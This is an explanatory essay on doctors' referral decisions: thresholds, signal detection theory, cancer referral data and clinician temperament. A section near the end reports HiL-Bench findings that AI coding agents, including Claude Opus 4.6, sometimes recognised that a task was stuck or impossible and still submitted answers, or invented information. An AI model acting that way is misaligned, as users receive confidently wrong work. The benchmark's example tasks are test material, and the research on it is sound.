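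Chance probably inflates this gap as well. The researchers used the same consultations to classify the doctors and to count the illnesses, so a doctor who happened to see several patients with heart attacks would move towards the highest group because of them. This matters most for doctors who saw few patients, and 53% of the highest group had fewer than 150 consultations in the three years. Some patients whom low referrers sent home may also have gone back a few days later and reached hospital through another doctor. The researchers would have counted these delayed diagnoses the same way as illnesses that nobody found.

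The researchers then compared deaths within 30 days among patients whom the doctors had not referred, and found no difference between the four groups. Blinkenberg and colleagues infer that the illnesses low referrers missed may have been less severe, but expect that some still harmed patients' health in the longer term.

### Did referral save the borderline patients?

Svedahl, Pape and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of altering referral threshold from out-of-hours primary care to hospital*, tried to isolate the borderline patients among 491,653 people aged 65 and over who contacted Norwegian out-of-hours services between 2008 and 2016. Directly comparing referred patients with those not referred would be misleading, because doctors refer the sickest patients, who are the most likely to die whatever the hospital does. Indeed, in a conventional analysis of the same data, the death rate in the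 first 10 days was 41% higher among referred patients.

The researchers therefore used an *instrumental variable*, something that changes whether a person gets a treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Their instrument was the doctor's tendency to refer, measured by the share of older, unfamiliar patients the doctor referred, excluding the patient in question. An older person who phones at night can't usually choose the doctor on duty, so whether they get one who refers readily is partly luck.

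Suppose that some doctors refer 20 of every 100 older patients to hospital and others refer 10. Suppose also that 2.0 of every 100 patients, referred or not, die in the first group and 2.1 in the second. If the patients and the rest of their care are alike, the 10 additional referrals prevented 0.1 deaths, or one death for every 100 borderline patients referred. Patients whom every doctor would refer, or whom none would, do not affect the difference.

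Svedahl and colleagues estimated that referral reduced borderline patients' death rate by almost half in the first 10 days (a hazard ratio of 0.53, where 1 means no difference). Over six months the hazard ratio was 0.72. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.31 to 0.91 and 0.54 to 0.97. Referral also added about three days in hospital during the first 10 days and increased patients' use of specialist clinics and GPs over the next six months.

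Lewis and Burton (2023), in *Understanding the consequences of GP referral thresholds*, found the study convincing on the whole but had several objections. Nobody knows how many patients were borderline, so the number of lives affected is unclear. The method fails if a doctor's referral habit is linked to survival other than through the referrals themselves, and Lewis and Burton give patients' health behaviours as one possible link. A doctor who refers readily might also be more careful in other ways. Lewis and Burton also say that the report of the study gives little detail on missing or faulty data, and they criticise the conventional analysis for leaving out patients' general health, which exaggerated the contrast between the two methods.

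Lewis and Burton conclude that the low referrers made some worse decisions. They accept that a difference in the first days could arise because low referrers agreed with more dying patients that they should stay at home, but they think this is a poor explanation for a difference that lasts six months.

This conclusion can be true even though Blinkenberg and colleagues found equal mortality among patients whom doctors sent home. They compared two groups of people at home, while Svedahl and colleagues compared borderline patients at home with similar patients in hospital. Suppose that 84 of every 1,000 patients are borderline, and that everyone at home has a 0.4% chance of dying within 30 days. Mortality at home will then be 0.4% for every doctor. But if going to hospital would cut the borderline patients' risk to 0.2%, doctors who keep them at home will have about one more death per 6,000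 patients than doctors who refer them. Comparing only people at home misses this difference because it leaves out the borderline patients who were referred.

The two findings constrain each other. If borderline patients at home were in much greater danger than the other patients there, the low referrers' patients at home should have died noticeably more often. Any benefit across all ages is therefore probably small. It could be larger among people over 65, who die more often and were the only people in Svedahl and colleagues' study. Blinkenberg and colleagues mention an earlier Norwegian study that found no link between referral practice and 30-day mortality, but one life saved in 6,000 would be very hard to detect among patients of all kinds.

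### Urgent cancer referrals in England

English GPs can urgently refer a patient with symptoms that might be cancer to see a specialist or have a test within two weeks. In *Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality*, Møller, Gildea and colleagues (2015) followed 215,284 cancer patients from 8,049 practices for up to four years after 2009. They included every cancer patient at these practices, however they were diagnosed, and so avoided comparing urgently referred patients with the rest.

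The researchers compared each practice's number of urgent referrals with the number expected for patients of the same ages and sexes. They also calculated its conversion rate, which was typically about 12%, and its *detection rate*, which is the share of all its cancer patients who were diagnosed through an urgent referral. The detection rate was typically about 43%. Unlike the conversion rate, it takes account of patients whom the GPs failed to refer urgently.

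Mortality was lower at practices that referred more and at those with higher detection rates, but it was not associated with the conversion rate. The 37% of patients whose practices made little use of urgent referral had a death rate 7% higher than patients at practices with moderate use. Where referrals and detection were both high, the death rate was 4% lower than at moderate-use practices. After four years, an estimated 52%, 49% and 47% of patients in the low, moderate and high groups had died. Møller and colleagues calculated that about 2,400 more patients might have been alive at that point if the low-use practices had referred like the moderate-use ones.

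That number is correct only if referral caused the difference. Practices that refer readily may be better in other ways. Earlier diagnosis also makes survival look longer even if the patient dies on the same day, because survival is counted from diagnosis. Møller and colleagues cite evidence that introducing referral guidelines brought diagnosis forward by an average of 5.4 days, which is probably too little to explain the whole gap. A later study of 1.4 million patients diagnosed from 2011 to 2015 found a similar pattern. It also found fewer late-stage cancers at practices that referred more, except for bowel cancer. This supports the idea that referral led to many cancers being found while they were easier to treat.

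A high conversion rate may fail to predict survival because a practice can reach it either by recognising cancer early or by waiting until the symptoms are unmistakable. The detection rate is more informative, but it varies too much by chance to be used to judge a single practice. A typical practice had only 28 new cancer patients a year, and Abel and colleagues found that chance explained 78% of the variance in detection rates and 65% in conversion rates. Comparing nine in ten practices with acceptable reliability would take about four months of data on referral rates but nearly 17 years on detection rates.

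Round, Ashworth and colleagues (2021) report in *Cancer detection via primary care urgent referral and association with practice characteristics* that urgent referrals rose nationally from 0.90 million in 2009/10 to 2.25 million in 2018/19. The conversion rate fell from 10.8% to 7.3%, while the detection rate rose from 41% to 52%. Someone who looked only at the conversion rate would conclude that GPs had become worse at choosing whom to refer.

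Referrals rose by 1.34 million a year and the cancers they found rose by 66,172, or one for every 20 additional referrals. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the number of cancers in the database rose by 34%. If referrals and the cancers they found had also grown by 34%, there would have been about 1.04 million fewer referrals and 33,000 fewer cancers found than there actually were. That is one cancer for every 31 referrals, so the referrals beyond the expected growth were on average close to NICE's 3% threshold. The calculation is rough, since more testing may itself have added to the number of recorded cancers.

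A campaign against "unnecessary" referrals can therefore target the wrong error. If it told the practices with the lowest conversion rates to refer less, they would probably first stop referring borderline patients, a few of whom have cancer. It would overlook practices that rarely refer and wait for unmistakable symptoms, although Møller and colleagues found the highest mortality among patients of low-referring practices. They also found no sign that the association between more frequent referral and lower mortality weakened, even in the highest-referring tenth of practices. The study did not count the cost of the extra tests or the worry they cause, so it doesn't show that every practice should refer that often.

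In 2015, NICE lowered the cancer risk at which it usually recommends referral from 5% to 3%. Patients whose risk falls between those figures are the borderline cases that could show whether the change was right. But according to Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, nobody has robustly evaluated its effects, and existing research has found little change in the time to diagnosis. They propose setting a separate threshold for each type of cancer by comparing costs and benefits. The threshold would be lower where the first test is cheap and safe, such as a chest X-ray, and higher where it is an endoscopy.

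## Skill at spotting hard cases versus willingness to ask

Suppose two family doctors, Dr Ames and Dr Bell, each see 100 patients, 10 of whom are ill, and each refer 20. Ames refers nine of the ill patients and Bell refers five. Their referral rates are the same, but Ames is much better at telling which patients need a referral. If a health service told both to refer fewer patients, Bell would probably miss even more of the ill ones. If it told both to refer more, nearly all of Ames's extra referrals would be healthy patients, because only one ill patient is left to find.

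*Signal detection theory* separates a decision maker's skill from its willingness to say yes. It treats a doctor's impression of a patient's need for referral as a number. Ill patients have higher numbers on average than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap because some ill patients seem well and some healthy ones seem ill. The doctor refers everyone whose number is above a cut-off.

Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The usual version of the theory assumes that each group's numbers follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same width, and it measures d′ in standard deviations. Calculating it takes only the hit rate H, which is the share of ill patients the doctor refers, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of healthy patients the doctor refers:

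d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The position is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. A doctor who refers at random has a d′ of 0, and a d′ of 4 is close to perfect.

The *criterion*, written c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the two averages:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A doctor with a positive c leans against referring, and one with a negative c leans towards it.

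Ames refers 90% of the ill patients and 12% of the healthy ones, which gives a d′ of 2.4 and a c of −0.06. Bell refers 50% and 17%, which gives a d′ of 1.0 and a c of 0.48. So although both refer 20 patients, Bell is less skilled and has a stricter criterion. With Ames's criterion, Bell would refer about 37 patients. To catch 9 of the 10 ill patients, as Ames does, Bell would have to refer about 65.

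### GPs and possible lung cancer

Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, used these measures to find out why English practices differ in their urgent cancer referrals. They recruited 216 GPs in equal numbers from four kinds of practice, which combined high or low conversion rates with high or low detection rates. Each GP read 44 short descriptions of invented patients who might have lung cancer and decided whether to refer each one urgently.

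The researchers calculated each patient's risk of lung cancer from age, smoking and one or two symptoms, such as a cough or weight loss. The GPs could also ask for a chest X-ray, which was normal for all but two patients. A normal X-ray lowers the risk, so the researchers counted a patient as needing urgent referral only if the risk before the X-ray was above 6.43%, instead of NICE's usual threshold of 3%. Half the patients met that standard.

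The GPs urgently referred 46% of the patients who needed it and 23% of those who did not. Their d′ averaged 0.77 and ranged from −0.28 to 1.91. Given one patient of each kind, the typical GP would pick the right one to refer about 63% of the time. The average c was 0.50, so the GPs leaned against referring on average, but individual values ranged from −1.44 to 2.02.

The researchers made the task hard on purpose. The typical patient had a risk of about 8% if they needed referral and about 3% if they did not, and the researchers left out coughing up blood because it would have made the decision too easy. The GPs would have scored higher with more obvious cases, but the researchers argue that the test would then have been easier than the real decision. The GPs' reluctance to refer may be a habit from daily practice, where far fewer than half of patients with a cough or tiredness need an urgent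 referral.

GPs from practices with higher conversion rates had stricter criteria but no better discrimination. High conversion rates may therefore come from waiting for stronger evidence before referring, which would help explain why Møller and colleagues found no link between conversion rates and mortality. But the relationship between conversion rate and criterion was weak. Each additional percentage point in the conversion rate went with an increase of 0.06 in c, so a five-point difference would correspond to 0.3, less than half the standard deviation among the GPs. A practice's conversion rate is therefore a poor guide to any one of its doctors.

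The practice's detection rate was not related to either measure. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that patients may influence this rate more than GPs do, because a patient with undiagnosed cancer who goes straight to an emergency department lowers it without giving the GP a chance to refer. The test also covered only lung cancer, while the practices' records covered all cancers.

Discrimination did not improve with experience. GPs with at least 18 years in general practice had an average d′ of 0.66, compared with 0.83 for the least experienced group, although the researchers had not recruited a representative sample at each level of experience. Women had a slightly lower criterion than men (0.41 versus 0.62).

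The GPs' notes show how some of the errors arose. Three of the five patients whom GPs most often failed to refer were breathless. When GPs missed these three, their working diagnosis was a chronic lung disorder 75% of the time, and they mentioned cancer as a possibility only 11% of the time. Encouraging GPs to refer whenever they suspect cancer would do little for such patients, because most of the GPs didn't suspect it. The most common false alarms were patients with weight loss or a raised platelet count, and the GPs who referred them nearly always had cancer in mind. Some of those GPs might refer less if told to accept more risk, but teaching them that weight loss raises the risk only slightly in a particular kind of patient would improve their discrimination.

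### Threshold and accuracy across English practices

The GPs may act differently with real patients than they did with invented ones. Burton (2017) used real referrals to separate accuracy from threshold in 5,479 English practices, which diagnosed almost 1.1 million cancers between 2010 and 2014. Public records gave the hit rate (the detection rate) and the number of urgently referred patients who did not have cancer.

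To calculate a false alarm rate, Burton also needed the number of patients with worrying symptoms but no cancer, which nobody had counted. Burton estimated it from each practice's cancer cases, assuming that 3% of people who see a GP with such symptoms have cancer. On that assumption, practices urgently referred 47% of their patients with cancer and 12% of those with worrying symptoms but no cancer.

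Burton then plotted each practice's hit rate against its false alarm rate and fitted a curve. Practices at different points along the curve have the same accuracy but different thresholds. A practice above the curve finds more cancers than expected for its false alarm rate, so it is more accurate. By this test, 36.8% of practices had an unusually high or low threshold and 22% had unusually high or low accuracy. About half were unusual in neither respect.

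The percentages suggest that practices differ more in willingness to refer than in skill, but they don't show how much of the variation each explains. The number of outliers depends on how precisely each is measured as well as how much practices really differ. The accuracy measure also reflects things GPs don't control, such as how many patients go directly to an emergency department.

Burton estimated that if every practice referred as readily as the highest-referring fifth, urgent referrals would rise by 36.9%, but the number of cancers found through them would rise by only 3.3%. National figures for the decade to 2018/19 suggest a much larger gain in detection from extra referrals, since the two rose together. Burton's estimate compares different practices in the same period, whereas the national figures follow changes over time, during which GPs may also have received better guidance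 about whom to refer. Even so, the estimate is a reason not to rely on more referrals alone. Like Kostopoulou and colleagues, Burton argues for helping GPs to choose more accurately.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) found that radiologists who gave more positive diagnoses also missed more cases. If they differed only in their willingness to give a positive diagnosis, those who gave more should have missed fewer. The study covered 4.7 million chest X-rays read by 3,199 radiologists for emergency departments in the US veterans' health system. An X-ray usually went to whichever radiologist was on duty, so radiologists at the same hospital and time of day should have had similar patients.

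The researchers counted a case as missed if a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next 10 days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile for diagnosis to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Yet radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. The pattern was stronger at the 44 sites where the researchers found no sign that patients' ages differed between radiologists, so differences between patients are unlikely to explain it. The radiologists who diagnosed most must have been worse at telling which patients had pneumonia.

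A radiologist deciding whether to diagnose pneumonia faces the same kind of choice as a GP deciding whether to refer, although the radiologist isn't asking anyone for help. Diagnosing too often leads to unnecessary treatment, while diagnosing too rarely leaves sick people untreated. Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill and a view of how bad each error is. On average, the radiologists acted as if a missed case were 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. They would therefore diagnose pneumonia whenever they thought its probability was above about 13%.

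When misses are that serious, a less skilled radiologist has good reason to diagnose pneumonia more often. An expert can look at a slightly cloudy X-ray and be almost certain that the cloudiness is harmless. A colleague who can't tell should treat the patient, because the chance of pneumonia remains too high to ignore. In the model, less skilled radiologists have high diagnosis rates largely because of this kind of caution.

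The same is true of Dr Ames and Dr Bell. Suppose missing an illness is 20 times as bad as making a referral, so each should refer any patient with more than a one in 20 chance of being ill. Before the examination, every patient has a one in 10 chance. After examining a healthy patient, Ames can usually put the chance below one in 20, but Bell often can't. With the d′ values calculated earlier, Ames should refer about 26 of 100 patients and Bell about 64.

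Both doctors would then use the same escalation threshold of 95% and be equally afraid of error. But their criteria (c) would be −0.3 and −0.8, because c measures the cut-off on the scale of the doctor's impressions, and the same impression is weaker evidence when it comes from Bell. Differences in c between the GPs in the lung cancer study could therefore partly come from differences in skill.

Now suppose the health service sets both doctors a target of 45 referrals per 100 patients. The total number of referrals hardly changes, but the doctors miss about 2.4 ill patients between them instead of 1.7. To meet the target, Ames has to refer people who are almost certainly well, while Bell has to send home people who might easily be ill.

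Chan and colleagues simulated a similar policy by giving every radiologist the same diagnostic cut-off, which in their model means the same diagnosis rate. Even the best uniform rate did more harm than letting radiologists choose their own. It reduced unnecessary diagnoses but increased misses, which do more harm. Setting a different cut-off for each level of skill helped only slightly. Combining the judgements of two radiologists closed 35% of the gap between current performance and perfect diagnosis, but this is an upper limit because it assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. A uniform rate would beat training the least skilled radiologists only if the health system and the radiologists disagreed greatly about how bad a miss is.

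These simulations depend on the assumption that radiologists know how skilled they are and choose their cut-offs accordingly. A radiologist who is wrong about their own skill would look the same in the data as one with unusual views about the harm of a missed diagnosis. Some of what the model measures as skill may also be effort and practice rather than talent, because more skilled radiologists spent longer on their reports and chest X-rays made up a larger share of their work.

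The findings also affect how much to trust the Norwegian study of borderline patients by Svedahl and colleagues, which estimated whether referral saves lives by using each doctor's tendency to refer. The method works best if doctors who refer readily would refer everyone whom stricter doctors would refer, plus some others. When Chan and colleagues applied the same method to the radiologists, it gave the absurd result that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with untreated pneumonia. The Norwegian study would have underestimated the benefit of referral if high referrers were less skilled than low referrers, and overestimated it if they were more skilled.

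### Why the two studies disagree about skill

In the model of radiologists' decisions, removing differences in skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39%. Removing differences in how they weighed the two errors would reduce it by 29% and would have no significant effect on the variation in misses. Burton's results suggest a larger role for willingness and a different relationship between willingness and skill. Of the 610 practices with unusually high accuracy, 274 were unusually ready to refer and only 20 were unusually reluctant, whereas the radiologists most ready to diagnose were the least accurate.

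The method may have produced some of the pattern among practices, because a practice that by chance finds many of its cancers through urgent referral will look both more accurate and more willing to refer. The studies also measured different things, since the radiologists were individuals with similar patients, while each practice's figures average several GPs and reflect its own population.

The kind of work may matter too. An X-ray often contains enough information for an expert to see what a novice would overlook, but even a good GP may have little to go on when a patient reports tiredness and loss of appetite. Where the evidence is poor, even a doctor with excellent judgement can't have a high d′, and better tests would help more than training. Doctors will then differ less in skill, and more of the variation will come from how much risk they accept.

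### Coding agents with missing information

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, tests whether AI agents know when to ask. The researchers took 300 tasks from existing tests, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries, and planted three to five gaps in each. Of the 1,131 gaps, 42% were missing details, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. One task is to count the "quick pit stops" in motor races, but it gives no time limit for a quick stop. Another is about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

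The agent can find many of the gaps only after it starts work and looks at the code or the database. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore, but only 11% when it had just the written request. The agent can ask a simulated human at any time. A separate AI model compares the question with the list of planted gaps and returns a prepared answer if the question matches one. Otherwise, it tells the agent only that the question is irrelevant.

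Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking and that at least one model usually solved when given all the missing information. An agent therefore can't do well by guessing, and most failures don't come from a lack of programming ability.

They score the questions in two ways. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that target a planted gap, which is similar to a doctor's conversion rate. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, which is similar to the detection rate. The combined score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

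Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. An agent that resolves 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which only 8% are relevant, gets an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

The table gives the results for the four models in the original study. An agent passes a task if it succeeds in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide to ask | Recall | Precision |
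|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
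| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

The fall in pass rates makes the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass. An agent with a 60% chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, will resolve all four gaps in a typical task only 13% of the time.

Precision and recall also don't separate discrimination from willingness to ask. Calculating d′ requires a false alarm rate, which can't be worked out without counting the moments when the agent could have asked but was right not to. Every task in the test has gaps, so the scores don't show how often an agent would interrupt a user whose instructions were complete. Precision can also be low because the agent asked sensible questions about details other than the gaps the researchers planted.

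Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, as of December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 passes 79.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 passes 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra passes 65.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% on the same leaderboard, well above its average in the original study, so the new scores are best compared with each other rather than with the study's.

Even the best of these agents may still overlook many gaps. If gaps and attempts were independent, an agent that resolved 80% of the gaps would resolve all four in a typical task 41% of the time. It would do so at least once in three attempts 79% of the time, but a user who let it try only once would get a wrong result more than half the time. The pass rates also don't show whether the newer models choose better questions or just ask more.

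Programming ability does not guarantee good judgement about when to ask. Claude Opus 5 passes 57% of HiL-Bench tasks but 99.4% of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, a software engineering test on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page. The tasks and harnesses differ, so the two scores are only roughly comparable.

### Noticing a gap and acting on it

An agent that rarely asks may not notice that anything is missing, or may notice and carry on anyway. To tell these cases apart, Trinh and colleagues sorted more than 3,600 records of failed attempts with the help of another AI model.

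The two GPT models mostly acted on mistaken beliefs. They asked only one to two questions per task, and they failed in much the same ways whether or not they had someone to ask. When asked to find users with mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another case, it used a database column that, according to the documentation, did not exist. Much like the GPs who thought a breathless patient had a chronic lung disorder, these agents failed because they had an answer that seemed good enough and no apparent reason to ask.

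Gemini 3.1 Pro asked much more on the database tasks, at 6.6 questions per task, but only about a third of its questions were relevant. Many were too broad to get an answer. A user would find such an agent tiresome, but telling it to ask less would probably make it overlook more gaps, so it needs to ask narrower questions instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stated in its reasoning that it was stuck, or that the task was impossible, and then submitted an answer anyway. *HiL-Bench*, a summary of the research by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), reports that this happened in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. That figure comes from 20 failures on database tasks when the agent had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the share was still 40%, or eight of 20. The other three models also submitted answers despite clear evidence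 that the answers were wrong, in 29% to 35% of such failures. With so few cases, the difference between Claude and the others could easily be chance. But the failures show that an agent can detect a problem, have a way to ask about it, and still not ask.

The same thing happened with some of the GPs. Two of the five patients the GPs most often failed to refer had lost their appetite. In 35% of these misses, the GP was too uncertain to give any diagnosis, and in 28% the GP listed cancer as a possibility. These GPs had noticed a reason for concern but did not refer the patient urgently, though some may have made a routine referral, which the study counted as a miss.

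Making it easier or more rewarding to ask can help a delegate that notices its doubts but suppresses them. It will do much less for a delegate that has no doubts. That delegate needs better information or practice at recognising what is missing. One way to tell the two apart is to press the delegate to ask more and see whether its new questions are useful. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) found in *HiL-Dynamics* that firmer instructions to ask raised agents' pass rates in several commercial harnesses, so at least some of their silence came from unwillingness. The agents still did much worse than when given all the information at the start, and they still left many gaps unresolved.

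## Risk aversion and tolerance of uncertainty

Two doctors may agree that the man with chest pain is 95% likely to be safe at home, and agree on how bad missing a heart attack would be, yet only one sends him to hospital. A popular explanation is temperament. Researchers have mostly studied risk aversion, tolerance of ambiguity and stress from uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in outcomes.

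*Greater tolerance of uncertainty facilitates thriving in doctors entering postgraduate training* defines ambiguity as a property of a situation that makes it hard to understand, and uncertainty as a person's awareness that they lack information. The man's pain is ambiguous if it has some features of a strained muscle and some of a heart attack. A doctor with a low tolerance of ambiguity finds it hard to leave such a case unresolved, and may refer the man to get a definite answer even if the risk is low.

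Stress from uncertainty is an emotional reaction to not knowing, and a doctor who decides alone bears it even when the decision is right. Suppose again that a question carries a loss of 1 and an error a loss of 4, so the threshold is 75%. If worry adds a loss of 0.4 for the doctor in each unresolved case, and a referral removes that worry, the threshold rises to 85%.

But a doctor can also avoid worry by not dwelling on what might be wrong. Begin, Hidrue and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Association of Self-reported Primary Care Physician Tolerance for Uncertainty* that some doctors unconsciously suppress their uncertainty and settle on a diagnosis too early. Stress could then make a doctor ask less. The broader term *tolerance of uncertainty* covers everything a person thinks, feels and does in response to knowing that they don't know something.

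### What the questionnaires ask

Researchers usually measure these traits by asking doctors how strongly they agree with a list of statements. In *Risk Aversion and Costs*, Fiscella and Franks (2000) used a six-item risk scale about life in general, with statements such as "I enjoy taking risks" and "I consider security an important element in every aspect of my life". Their anxiety scale is about medical work and has statements such as "I usually feel anxious when I am not sure of a diagnosis". *Temporal changes in tolerance of uncertainty among medical students* reproduces a seven-item ambiguity scale, also about life in general, including the statement "Before any important task, I must know how long it will take".

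The scales overlap. For example, the risk scale also includes "I try to avoid situations that have uncertain outcomes", which a doctor could agree with because of any of the three traits. *The Hidden Influences* (Shashar et al., 2025) used five scales to survey 146 primary care doctors in southern Israel. Ambiguity and stress scores correlated at 0.63, so the two scales shared about 40% of their variation. Stress scores also correlated at 0.49 with fear of malpractice claims. The risk-taking scale overlapped less with the others.

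In the study by Shashar and colleagues, a high score on the ambiguity scale probably meant low tolerance of ambiguity, although they describe it as high tolerance. The scale's statements mostly describe discomfort, and the doctors with high scores were the most stressed.

### Evidence that temperament affects referral

GPs who refer a lot are more likely to say they refer to be on the safe side. Ringberg and colleagues compared the highest-referring quarter of their 44 Norwegian GPs with the lowest. The high referrers gave "to avoid overlooking anything" as a reason for 32.7% of their referrals, and the low referrers for 11.9%. If each quarter contained 11 GPs with 100 consultations each, the high referrers made about 20 referrals per 100 consultations and the low referrers about 8. On that assumption, the wish to avoid overlooking something played a part in nearly half of the additional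 referrals.

Worry about overlooking something may not have caused these referrals, because the GPs could give several reasons for each one. A GP who is poor at recognising serious illness has more reason to worry about missing it, so the answer may reflect skill as well as temperament. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the percentages suggest. In the analysis that used each GP's exact referral rate, GPs with higher rates were clearly less likely to reject this reason outright, but not clearly more likely to say that it fitted fairly or very well.

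The strongest link between a measured trait and a decision comes from an American emergency department. *Triage decisions for emergency department patients with chest pain* (Pearson, Goldman and Orav, 1995) compared doctors' risk-taking scores with their decisions about patients with acute chest pain over a year. Doctors with high scores admitted 31% of these patients to hospital, those with medium scores 44% and those with low scores 53%. The differences remained after adjustment for clinical factors. Scores for stress from uncertainty did not predict admission.

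Four to six weeks later, the researchers also checked on the patients whom the doctors had sent home. Of the risk-takers' 92 patients, 91 were alive and the researchers had lost track of one. Of the risk-avoiders' 66 patients, 64 were alive, one was lost to follow-up and one had died of heart disease. These numbers are far too small to show which group had the better threshold.

Fiscella and Franks studied spending by 173 primary care physicians in and around Rochester, New York. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, they found that physicians who were one standard deviation more risk-averse generated 2.4% more spending per patient. The figure was 2.1% when they also adjusted for whether the physicians were family physicians or internists (specialists in adult medicine). Fiscella and Franks found no link between spending and anxiety from uncertainty.

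They cite an earlier study of only 20 internists at one clinic, which linked both traits to higher charges. One standard deviation more anxiety was associated with 17% higher charges in the month after a visit. So even the studies that found an effect differ on which trait matters. Spending is also only indirect evidence about referral, because it includes laboratory tests and other care.

Blinkenberg and colleagues suggest that Norway's low-referring out-of-hours doctors are more willing to wait and see because they tolerate more risk. Their register data did not include a measure of the doctors' temperament, so this is an interpretation of the referral rates and not separate evidence.

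### Evidence that it matters little

Holtgrave, Lawler and Spann (1991), in *Physicians' Risk Attitudes, Laboratory Usage, and Referral Decisions*, surveyed the 14 doctors at an academic family practice, and 12 replied. The doctors' attitudes to risk were good predictors of how often they ordered certain laboratory tests, but not of how often they referred patients. For example, willingness to take physical risks correlated at 0.91 with the use of complete blood counts.

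Both results are weak evidence. The survey's 15 questions and the 17 laboratory tests make 255 possible pairs. With 12 doctors, chance alone would produce two or three correlations strong enough to explain half the variation in a test. A correlation between risk attitude and referral had to reach almost 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one.

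The Rochester survey provides a better test because researchers matched it to the physicians' referrals in 1995. Risk-averse physicians referred more, but this link disappeared once researchers adjusted for factors such as the physician's sex, specialty, years in practice and range of diagnoses.

Internists refer more than family physicians and were also more risk-averse in this survey, so specialty might explain both the referrals and the risk aversion. Alternatively, risk-averse medical students might choose internal medicine and then refer more because of the way internists work. In that case, adjusting for specialty removes part of the real effect of risk aversion.

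In *Referral determinants in Swiss primary care* (Tandjung, Morell and colleagues, 2017), 90 doctors recorded 24,774 consultations and completed two questionnaires about uncertainty. Before adjustment, doctors with more anxiety and more concern about bad outcomes seemed to refer more, but neither link was statistically significant after adjustment for patients, working conditions and the other scales. Only the scale about the actions doctors take when they are unsure still predicted referral, with each additional point associated with 12.5% higher odds. This may mostly show that doctors who say they act on their doubts really do act on them.

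Begin and colleagues asked 217 primary care doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital whether they agreed with a single statement, "I find the uncertainty involved in patient care disconcerting". Doctors who agreed ordered several common tests less often than doctors who disagreed. For instance, their odds of ordering a complete blood count were about a third lower. Most people would expect the opposite, though the result fits the idea that some doctors suppress their doubts.

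The two groups' patients saw specialists about equally often, with a difference of 2% (95% confidence interval: 4% fewer visits to 7% more). This makes a large effect unlikely, although specialist visits are not quite the same as referrals.

Shashar and colleagues measured the most traits and kinds of care. They scored the 146 Israeli doctors on scales for risk-taking, ambiguity, stress, fear of malpractice claims and empathy, and compared the scores with how much the doctors' patients used 17 services from 2011 to 2017. Together, the scores explained a median of 2.3% of the variation in the use of each service. Patients' characteristics explained 18.9%.

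The scales explained somewhat more of the variation in visits to lung specialists (3.2%), neurologists (5.2%) and rheumatologists (5.6%). They explained the largest share, 10.4%, for all emergency department visits. But empathy alone explained 7.0% of the variation in those visits, compared with 3.6% for stress and 0.7% for risk-taking.

An effect this small could still be real. Stress from uncertainty explained 1.5% of the variation in visits to neurologists, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.12. If doctors under more stress referred more, the patients of a doctor one standard deviation above average in stress would make about 61 neurologist visits per 1,000 patients a year instead of 58, a rise of about 5%. That is not far from the 2.4% that Fiscella and Franks found for risk aversion and spending. Some of the positive and negative studies may therefore have measured the same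 small effect, which was statistically significant in some samples but not in others.

### Why the effect looks so small

Shashar and colleagues suggest that questionnaires may measure temperament poorly, but inconsistent answers can't be the whole explanation. Studies that reported the scales' *reliability*, or how well their items agree with one another, mostly found values between 0.75 and 0.85. At a reliability of 0.75, a true correlation of 0.20 would appear as 0.17.

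More worryingly, the scales may measure something other than behaviour. Doctors may describe themselves as calmer than they are, or they may feel anxious and act no differently. A team in Yorkshire built a scale for emergency doctors with a reliability of 0.92 (*Is emergency doctors' tolerance of clinical uncertainty on a novel measure*). Doctors who scored high for tolerance also reported greater resilience, so even a highly reliable scale may partly measure how well doctors are coping.

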